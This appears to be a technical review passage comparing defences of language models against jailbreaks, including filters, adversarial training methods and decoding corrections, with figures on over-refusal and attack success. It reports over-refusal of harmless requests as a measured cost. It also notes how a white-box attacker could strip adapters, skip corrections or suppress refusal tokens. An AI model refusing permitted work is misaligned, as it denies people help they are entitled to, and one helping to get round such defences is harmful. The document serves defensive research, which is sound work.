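The perplexity filter has the same problem as R2D2. It leaves every knowledge score unchanged, so Zhang and colleagues say it is often the safest default for general-purpose assistants. But it refused between 43% and 45% of ordinary requests on all six models, which would make an assistant close to unusable. Exam questions are fluent and pass the filter easily, while real users' requests are more varied. The threshold may have been too strict, since Jain and colleagues' windowed filter flagged only about one harmless prompt in ten.

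Llama Guard caused hardly any extra refusals in the two refusal tests and did not affect accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K), but accuracy on health questions fell from 49% to 15%. A developer who tested it only on GSM8K would miss this drop. SmoothLLM's main drawback is extra computation. It made the model write six times as many tokens and raised the average response time from 8 seconds to 47.

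Self-Defend blocked almost every harmful request and refused about half of XSTest, much like a model trained with MixAT. It also refused over a third of ordinary requests and made the model much worse at mathematics. The results were worse on Mistral 7B, where it refused 81% of XSTest and lowered GSM8K from 55% to about 1%. MixAT looks reasonable by comparison. Qwen 32B trained with MixAT refused 53% of XSTest, but it answered 90% of the 40 blunt harmless requests, kept its knowledge, and needs no extra computation per request.

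This comparison is rough because the models and scoring differ and because Zhang and colleagues tested no adversarially trained model. They also measured safety with plain harmful requests and no jailbreaks, so the table shows each defence's side effects but not how well it resists attacks. This particularly disadvantages the perplexity filter, which is designed to catch gibberish suffixes.

Operators can adjust external defences for different users, an advantage that a benchmark can't measure. For example, they can loosen a filter for a hospital's doctors and keep it strict for the public. Over-refusal from adversarial training is in the weights, so it affects everyone who uses that model.

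### Reasoning, code and agents

*MixAT*, Xhonneux and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues all measure knowledge with multiple-choice questions. None of them gives separate results for programming, long written reasoning or agents that use tools. These are now major uses of language models, and good MMLU scores don't show that a hardened model can still do them.

Related methods have had mixed effects on benign performance. The reasoning models that Shah and colleagues hardened lost more on MMLU than models trained with MixAT usually do. Penman's overlay made its model far worse at copying random strings, which an agent might need to do with a password or a file name. Qwen 7B, however, got better at school mathematics after training with its safety neurons switched off.

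Agents are also more exposed to over-refusal than chatbots are, because one refusal can stop a whole task. If a model wrongly refuses 2% of steps, and the refusals are independent, the chance that it completes a task of 50 steps without one is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 36\%$$

A chatbot with the same refusal rate would annoy one user in fifty. Security work is probably the worst case, since an agent that fixes vulnerabilities constantly reads and writes text that sounds like an attack. A developer who wants a hardened model for such work should compare how many whole tasks it completes before and after training, because the refusal rate on single questions will greatly understate the damage.

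## Setting the balance between robustness and benign performance

Published hardened models usually come from a short search over settings, so they don't show the best balance a developer could reach. Xhonneux and colleagues expect that better settings alone will improve the balance considerably. A developer can adjust it by changing the training data, the training settings, or the finished model. Changing the finished model takes the least computation, but anyone who has the weights may be able to undo the change.

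### Before training: benign data and safe answers

The retain loss mainly protects the kinds of harmless request that the benign data contains, so a developer should include blunt commands, a style that R2D2 partly learned to refuse. Suppose 90% of the harmful examples and a share q of the benign ones are blunt commands, with n benign examples for each harmful one. The share of blunt commands that are harmful is then

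$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+nq}$$

| Benign examples per harmful one | Benign examples that are blunt commands | Blunt commands that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5% | 72% |
| 7 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 1 | 30% | 75% |

CAT uses seven benign examples for each harmful one, while Hu and colleagues use equal numbers. A developer who copies the equal mixture therefore has to be more careful about how the examples are phrased, including their use of alarming words such as "kill".

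The best evidence for adding harmless prompts that look harmful comes from reinforcement learning experiments by Wen and colleagues. Training on these prompts instead of plain harmless ones nearly doubled the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered.

Training on a few harmless requests that look harmful is probably not enough to prevent over-refusal. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents LATPC, a method that trains on 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 ordinary harmless ones and 128 harmless ones that look harmful, taken from the OR-Bench benchmark. Those 128 made up just over 1% of the training data. Before any later correction, the trained Llama 3 8B still refused 52.3% of OR-Bench test prompts, up from 10.0% for the original model.

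The developer also chooses the safe answers used in training. Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained Llama 3 on its own answers and got much less over-refusal than with supervised safe answers, though the wording of the answers may explain only part of the gap. Still, having the original model write the refusals takes little computation and avoids teaching the model a single stock phrase.

### During training

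#### Perturbation size and number of steps

A larger radius ε lets the inner loop find stronger attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma 2B with CAPO, using values of ε from 0.00125 to 0.3 and several values of the preference strength β. At one extreme, the models were very robust but had no useful MMLU score. At the other, they were slightly more capable than the original model but less robust, so very weak adversarial training can reduce robustness.

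Fu and Wang tried seven radii between 0 and 0.1 on Vicuna and Qwen 2.5 7B. As the radius grew, the quality of Vicuna's answers fell quickly with CAT but more slowly with their variant, ER-CAT. Fu and Wang gave the adversarial losses a lower weight in ER-CAT, which could explain much of the difference. A developer should therefore tune the radius and the loss weight together.

The number of steps limits the search too. With steps of length η, n steps can move an embedding at most nη. Fu and Wang used ten steps of 0.01, so their search could reach a distance of 0.1. At their usual radius of 0.05, it could reach the edge in five steps. Raising the radius above 0.1 would have had no effect without more or longer steps.

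Hu and colleagues avoid tuning both by making the radius practically unlimited. Starting with few steps makes sense because one step did about as well as ten against GCG on Gemma 2B.

Stronger training attacks don't always produce a more robust model. LATPC resembles ReFAT but removes the refusal direction only in the dimensions where harmful and harmless prompts differ most consistently. Yi and colleagues found that including more dimensions improved robustness up to about 80% of the total, but attacks succeeded more often beyond that point. Removing too much along those dimensions also made the model's text less fluent.

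#### Preference strength in CAPO

CAPO's β sets how much more the trained model must favour the safe answer than the original did. Under attack, the ratio of the safe answer's probability to the harmful one's has to exceed the original model's ratio on the clean prompt by a factor of

$$e^{1/(2\beta)}$$

This factor is 2.7 for β = 0.5, 7.4 for β = 0.25 and about 22,000 for β = 0.05. Halving β squares the factor, so the same small change in β can affect the model much more when β is low. This fits the results for Gemma, where smaller values of β increased robustness and reduced the MMLU score.

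#### The retain loss

Raising the weight on the retain loss is the most direct way to protect benign performance. On Llama 3, Hu and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.45 for DAT and 0.25 for CAT, with 0.5 each for the toward and away losses. These weights don't apply to a retain loss of a different form, because the losses have different scales.

The two common forms of the benign loss are cross-entropy, which raises the probability of an example answer, and a Kullback–Leibler (KL) term, which penalises any departure from the original model's predictions. Suppose the original model gives three acceptable openings probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the example answer uses the third. Before adversarial training changes the model, cross-entropy is already −ln 0.2 = 1.61, so training pushes the model towards the third opening even though its predictions needed no correction. The KL term is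 zero because the predictions still match the original model's. If adversarial training then gives a refusal a probability of 0.3 and shrinks the other three in proportion, the KL term rises to −ln 0.7 = 0.36 and starts to counteract the change.

*MixAT* reports results for the KL and cross-entropy versions of latent adversarial training on Zephyr 7B. The KL version answered 93.2% of XSTest prompts and the cross-entropy version 38.4%, but the KL version was hardly robust. Its score on the easy ARC questions also fell from 81.0% to 50.3%, so a KL term on ordinary conversations doesn't protect every ability.

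DAT's results are more encouraging, because Llama trained with DAT and a KL term had much better robustness and an unchanged MMLU score. Hu and colleagues chose the KL term after preliminary experiments but do not report its effect separately. I still expect the KL term to be the better default, since it doesn't teach the model to imitate an older chatbot's answers. With LoRA, it also needs no second copy of the model, because switching off the adapter gives the original predictions.

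#### Cut-offs and training length

Hu and colleagues removed CAT's cut-offs to improve robustness, while Fu and Wang only loosened them, to protect the quality of answers. These choices conflict less than they seem to, because Hu and colleagues used a KL term and measured benign performance with multiple-choice questions and XSTest, whereas Fu and Wang used cross-entropy and had a judge compare written answers. A developer who removes the cut-offs should therefore check written answers, since good scores on a multiple-choice test like MMLU don't show whether written answers got worse.

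Stopping earlier is another option. *MixAT* includes a CAT run on Zephyr with two passes over the data instead of five.

| Zephyr 7B | MMLU | ARC, easy | MT-Bench | XSTest answered | Combined attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.2 | 81.0 | 61.4 | 98.8% | 100% |
| CAT, five passes | 54.5 | 78.2 | 53.7 | 50.0% | 67.5% |
| CAT, two passes | 56.2 | 81.5 | 57.4 | 45.6% | 75.0% |

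The shorter run kept all of the model's measured knowledge and halved the drop in its MT-Bench score, while attacks succeeded on only three more of the 40 requests. It did not reduce over-refusal. The model seems to learn early in training to refuse requests that look suspicious, so stopping early can't replace better benign data.

### After training

#### Scaling the LoRA adapter

After training, a developer can scale the LoRA adapter's change to the weights, BA, by a constant s:

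$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

Setting s = 0 gives the original model, and s = 1 gives the trained one. The constant should multiply only one of the two matrices, because halving both would leave a quarter of the change.

*MixAT* tested seven scales from 0 to 1.5 on Zephyr models trained with CAT and MixAT. Attacks succeeded less often as the scale rose, and the success rate fell faster for MixAT. Above 1, both models lost a lot of benign performance because they over-refused. For MixAT, scales between 0.5 and 1.0 gave good robustness with little loss of benign performance.

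Scaling the adapter is probably the most convenient control, because one training run produces a range of models. These models share a random seed, so comparisons between them avoid the variation between runs, which is large for MixAT's XSTest scores. But the evidence covers only one base model, so a developer should retest the scaled model rather than assume that halving the adapter's scale halves the robustness.

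A white-box attacker who can change weights can set s to zero unless the developer has merged the adapter into the model. Merging helps only if the original model is private, because otherwise the attacker can download the original. Merging also doesn't prevent fine-tuning.

#### Moving harmless prompts back

Yi and colleagues compared the model's activations before and after LATPC training. Before training, harmless prompts that looked harmful were close to ordinary harmless ones. Afterwards, they were between the harmless and harmful prompts. This is direct evidence that adversarial training makes a model treat suspicious-looking requests more like harmful ones.

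LATPC corrects this while the model runs. At several layers, a linear classifier estimates the probability that a prompt is a suspicious-looking harmless one instead of an ordinary harmless one. If the probability exceeds a small threshold P₀, the method moves the activation h along the classifier's weight vector w by

$$\delta = \frac{\ln\frac{P_0}{1-P_0} - w\cdot h - b}{\|w\|}$$

where b is the classifier's constant term. This is the shortest move that brings the probability down to P₀. For example, if w · h + b = 3, the classifier gives a probability of 95%. With ‖w‖ = 2 and P₀ = 1%, the activation has to move by (−4.6 − 3)/2 = −3.8.

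The table shows the results against the optimised template attack, which combines a hand-written prompt with an automatically chosen suffix. ReFAT is a baseline with no such correction.

| Model | OR-Bench refused: original | LATPC, uncorrected | LATPC, corrected | ReFAT | Attack success: LATPC, uncorrected | LATPC, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.0% | 52.3% | 36.2% | 29.2% | 67.9% | 13.8% |
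| Mistral 7B | 22.5% | 83.1% | 45.0% | 45.7% | 10.7% | 26.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.1% | 48.5% | 33.1% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |

(The main results in the paper give 26.2% instead of 36.2% for the corrected Llama.)

The correction reduces over-refusal substantially, but all three models still refuse at least twice as many of these prompts as they did before training. The classifier also learned from OR-Bench prompts, so it may work less well on harmless requests from other sources.

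The formula doesn't guarantee that the correction applies only to harmless prompts that the model mistakes for harmful ones, as Yi and colleagues say it does. The classifier was trained without harmful prompts, and a harmful prompt probably looks at least as suspicious as a similar harmless one. The correction would then push both towards compliance, which fits the higher attack success rate on Mistral. The large improvement on Llama is harder to explain, because moving activations towards harmless prompts shouldn't make a model refuse more attacks. I wouldn't rely on that result until someone has replicated it.

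LATPC assumes that attackers can only query the model. Someone running the weights can leave out the correction, which on Llama would raise the attack's success rate from 13.8% to 67.9%. On Mistral, leaving it out would make the model harder to attack, but an attacker who can change activations could apply the same kind of shift to harmful requests.

#### Changing how the model picks tokens

Adaptive contrastive decoding (AdaCD) does not change the model's weights or activations. *Please refuse to answer me!* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) introduces the method and reports that when a model wrongly refuses a request, it often still assigns some probability to helpful openings. For example, when Qwen3 8B refused a harmless question about killing in a video game, "Sure" had a 0.41% probability as the first token.

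AdaCD runs the model twice for each of the first few tokens, once normally and once with an instruction to refuse everything. It subtracts the normal run's raw token scores from the refusal run's and converts the result into a distribution concentrated on refusal words. AdaCD makes refusal words more likely if both runs have the same most likely token and the normal run gives it nearly as high a probability as the refusal run does, and less likely otherwise.

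| Model | Harmless prompts refused, before | After | Harmful prompts refused, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32.6% | 16.6% | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 41.2% | 33.0% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 14.8% | 7.9% | 99.4% | 99.7% |

These are averages over three test sets of each kind. The results are good for ordinary chat models, but AdaCD may not help an adversarially trained one. A model trained with CAT may give "Sorry" such a high probability as the first word that both runs agree on it, and AdaCD would then strengthen the mistaken refusal.

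The harmful prompts in these results were plain requests without jailbreaks. A successful jailbreak makes the normal run start to comply, so the two runs differ and AdaCD reduces the chance of a refusal. An operator should therefore test AdaCD with jailbreaks before using it on a service where jailbreaks matter.

A white-box attacker has little reason to remove AdaCD, since it mostly helps honest users. But the attacker also controls decoding and can suppress refusal words for every request. SelfCD, an earlier method that always does this, lowered Llama 3's refusal rate on plain harmful requests from 99.3% to 91.5% in the same tests.

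Temperature, which sets how randomly the model picks tokens, is a simpler decoding control. *MixAT* found that, for Llama 3 trained with its method, temperature barely changed the average attack success rate, but a higher temperature made it more likely that at least one of ten answers was harmful. An operator can keep the temperature low on a hosted service, but people running their own copy of the model set it themselves.

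### Reading a trade-off curve

A trade-off curve plots robustness against benign performance for several versions of a model. Fu and Wang trained six versions of Vicuna with ER-CAT, changing only the strength of the penalty on singular values. Here they are in order of win rate, which measures answer quality.

| Penalty strength | Win rate | GCG success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 57.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.2 | 59.0% | 13.8% |
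| 1.0 | 59.7% | 16.2% |
| 0.5 | 65.1% | 16.4% |
| 0.8 | 68.3% | 17.0% |
| 0.6 | 70.3% | 30.0% |

Across the six versions, every improvement in win rate comes with a higher attack success rate, so all six lie on the trade-off curve. The penalty doesn't control a version's position on the curve, since the penalty values don't follow the order of the versions along it. The last step along the curve seems not worth taking, because it adds two points of win rate but raises GCG's success rate by 13 points.

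Hu and colleagues plotted robustness against compliance for Llama 3 8B, varying the retain weight and the number of attack steps. They measured compliance as the share of XSTest prompts the model answered, and robustness as the share of requests on which it withstood an attack with prompts from a diffusion model. At every level of compliance, DAT was more robust than CAT and MixAT with GCG. Even versions of DAT that answered nearly as many XSTest prompts as the original model were as robust as the earlier methods. However, the plot covers only the diffusion attack, and DAT's lead depends on that attack.

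#### Comparing methods at equal compliance

Refusing more requests also stops more attacks, so two methods are only comparable when they refuse about the same share of harmless requests. Suppose method A has two checkpoints. The first answers 40% of harmless requests and withstands 85% of attacks, and the second answers 60% and withstands 65%. Method B has one checkpoint, which answers 50% and withstands 70%. B looks less robust than A's first checkpoint but more robust than its second. Linear interpolation between A's checkpoints gives 75% of attacks withstood when 50% of harmless requests are answered, compared with B's 70%, so A is probably the better method.

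In some published results, models that refuse benign prompts at similar rates differ widely in robustness. On Llama 3, CAT and DAT answered the same share of XSTest prompts, but the diffusion attack succeeded far more often against CAT. On Mistral, LATPC and ReFAT refused nearly the same share of OR-Bench prompts, but the optimised template succeeded on 26.4% of requests with LATPC and 96.9% with ReFAT.

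Small differences between curves mean little, because the measurements on both axes are noisy. In *MixAT*, three runs of the same five attacks against one CAT model gave combined success rates of 70%, 40% and 55%. The paper also reports on ten versions of Zephyr trained with different shares of reworded requests. They answered between 41.2% and 93.6% of XSTest, with no clear trend. The standard deviation across the ten was about 17 points, not much more than the 12.8 points between runs with identical settings. The best score among ten such models is probably partly luck, so a developer who picks that model should test it again on new prompts.

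### Choosing between two checkpoints

The right point on a curve depends on how many requests are harmful. Let h be that share, and let checkpoint B refuse more than checkpoint A. If B lowers the attack success rate by Δs and refuses an extra share Δr of harmless requests, the number of harmless requests refused for each harmful answer prevented is

$$K = \frac{(1-h)\,\Delta r}{h\,\Delta s}$$

*MixAT* reports results for two versions of Llama 3 8B. Model A, trained on reworded requests without perturbation, has a combined attack success rate of 70% and refuses 15.6% of XSTest. Model B, trained with MixAT, has a combined attack success rate of 25% and refuses 60% of XSTest. The drop in attack success, Δs, is therefore 0.45, and the rise in XSTest refusals, Δr, is 0.444. The last column below assumes that only 2% of harmless requests resemble XSTest and that the two models refuse the rest equally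 often.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Harmful answers prevented per million requests | K if all harmless requests resemble XSTest | K if 2% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45,000 | 9 | 0.2 |
| 1% | 4,500 | 98 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 450 | 986 | 20 |
| 0.01% | 45 | 9,866 | 197 |

Suppose the operator would accept 100 refused harmless requests to prevent one harmful answer. If all harmless traffic looked like XSTest, B would be the better choice when 1% of requests are harmful, but A would be better at 0.1%. Under the 2% assumption, B is still better at 0.1%, and A becomes better only when fewer than about one request in 5,000 is harmful.

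The second assumption is more realistic for most services. XSTest's prompts are deliberately borderline, to detect over-refusal, so they don't represent ordinary traffic. The measured refusal rate also depends heavily on which borderline prompts are used. Qi, Lyu and colleagues found that the original Llama 3 refused 5.2% of XSTest but 67.2% of OR-Bench, while Yi and colleagues found that it refused only 10.0% of their 130 OR-Bench prompts.

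An operator should therefore measure Δr on a random sample of the requests it receives. If a model refuses 100 of 10,000 harmless requests, the 95% confidence interval for the true refusal rate is about 0.8% to 1.2%. Someone has to check that the refused requests were harmless, but they don't need to read the rest of the sample.

Δs should be chosen with the same care, because the combined rate assumes that everyone with a harmful request tries every attack in the set. If they all sent only plain harmful requests, which succeeded 22.5% of the time on A and 0% on B, Δs would be 0.225 and every K in the table would double. At a harmful share of 1%, and if all harmless traffic were like XSTest, this alone would change the choice from B to A.

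For a model whose weights are public, Δs has to be measured under the strongest attack outsiders can run, including fine-tuning. If that attack breaks both checkpoints on nearly every request, Δs is close to zero and K becomes very large. B's extra refusals would then inconvenience honest users while stopping only people who neither fine-tune the model nor download a modified version.
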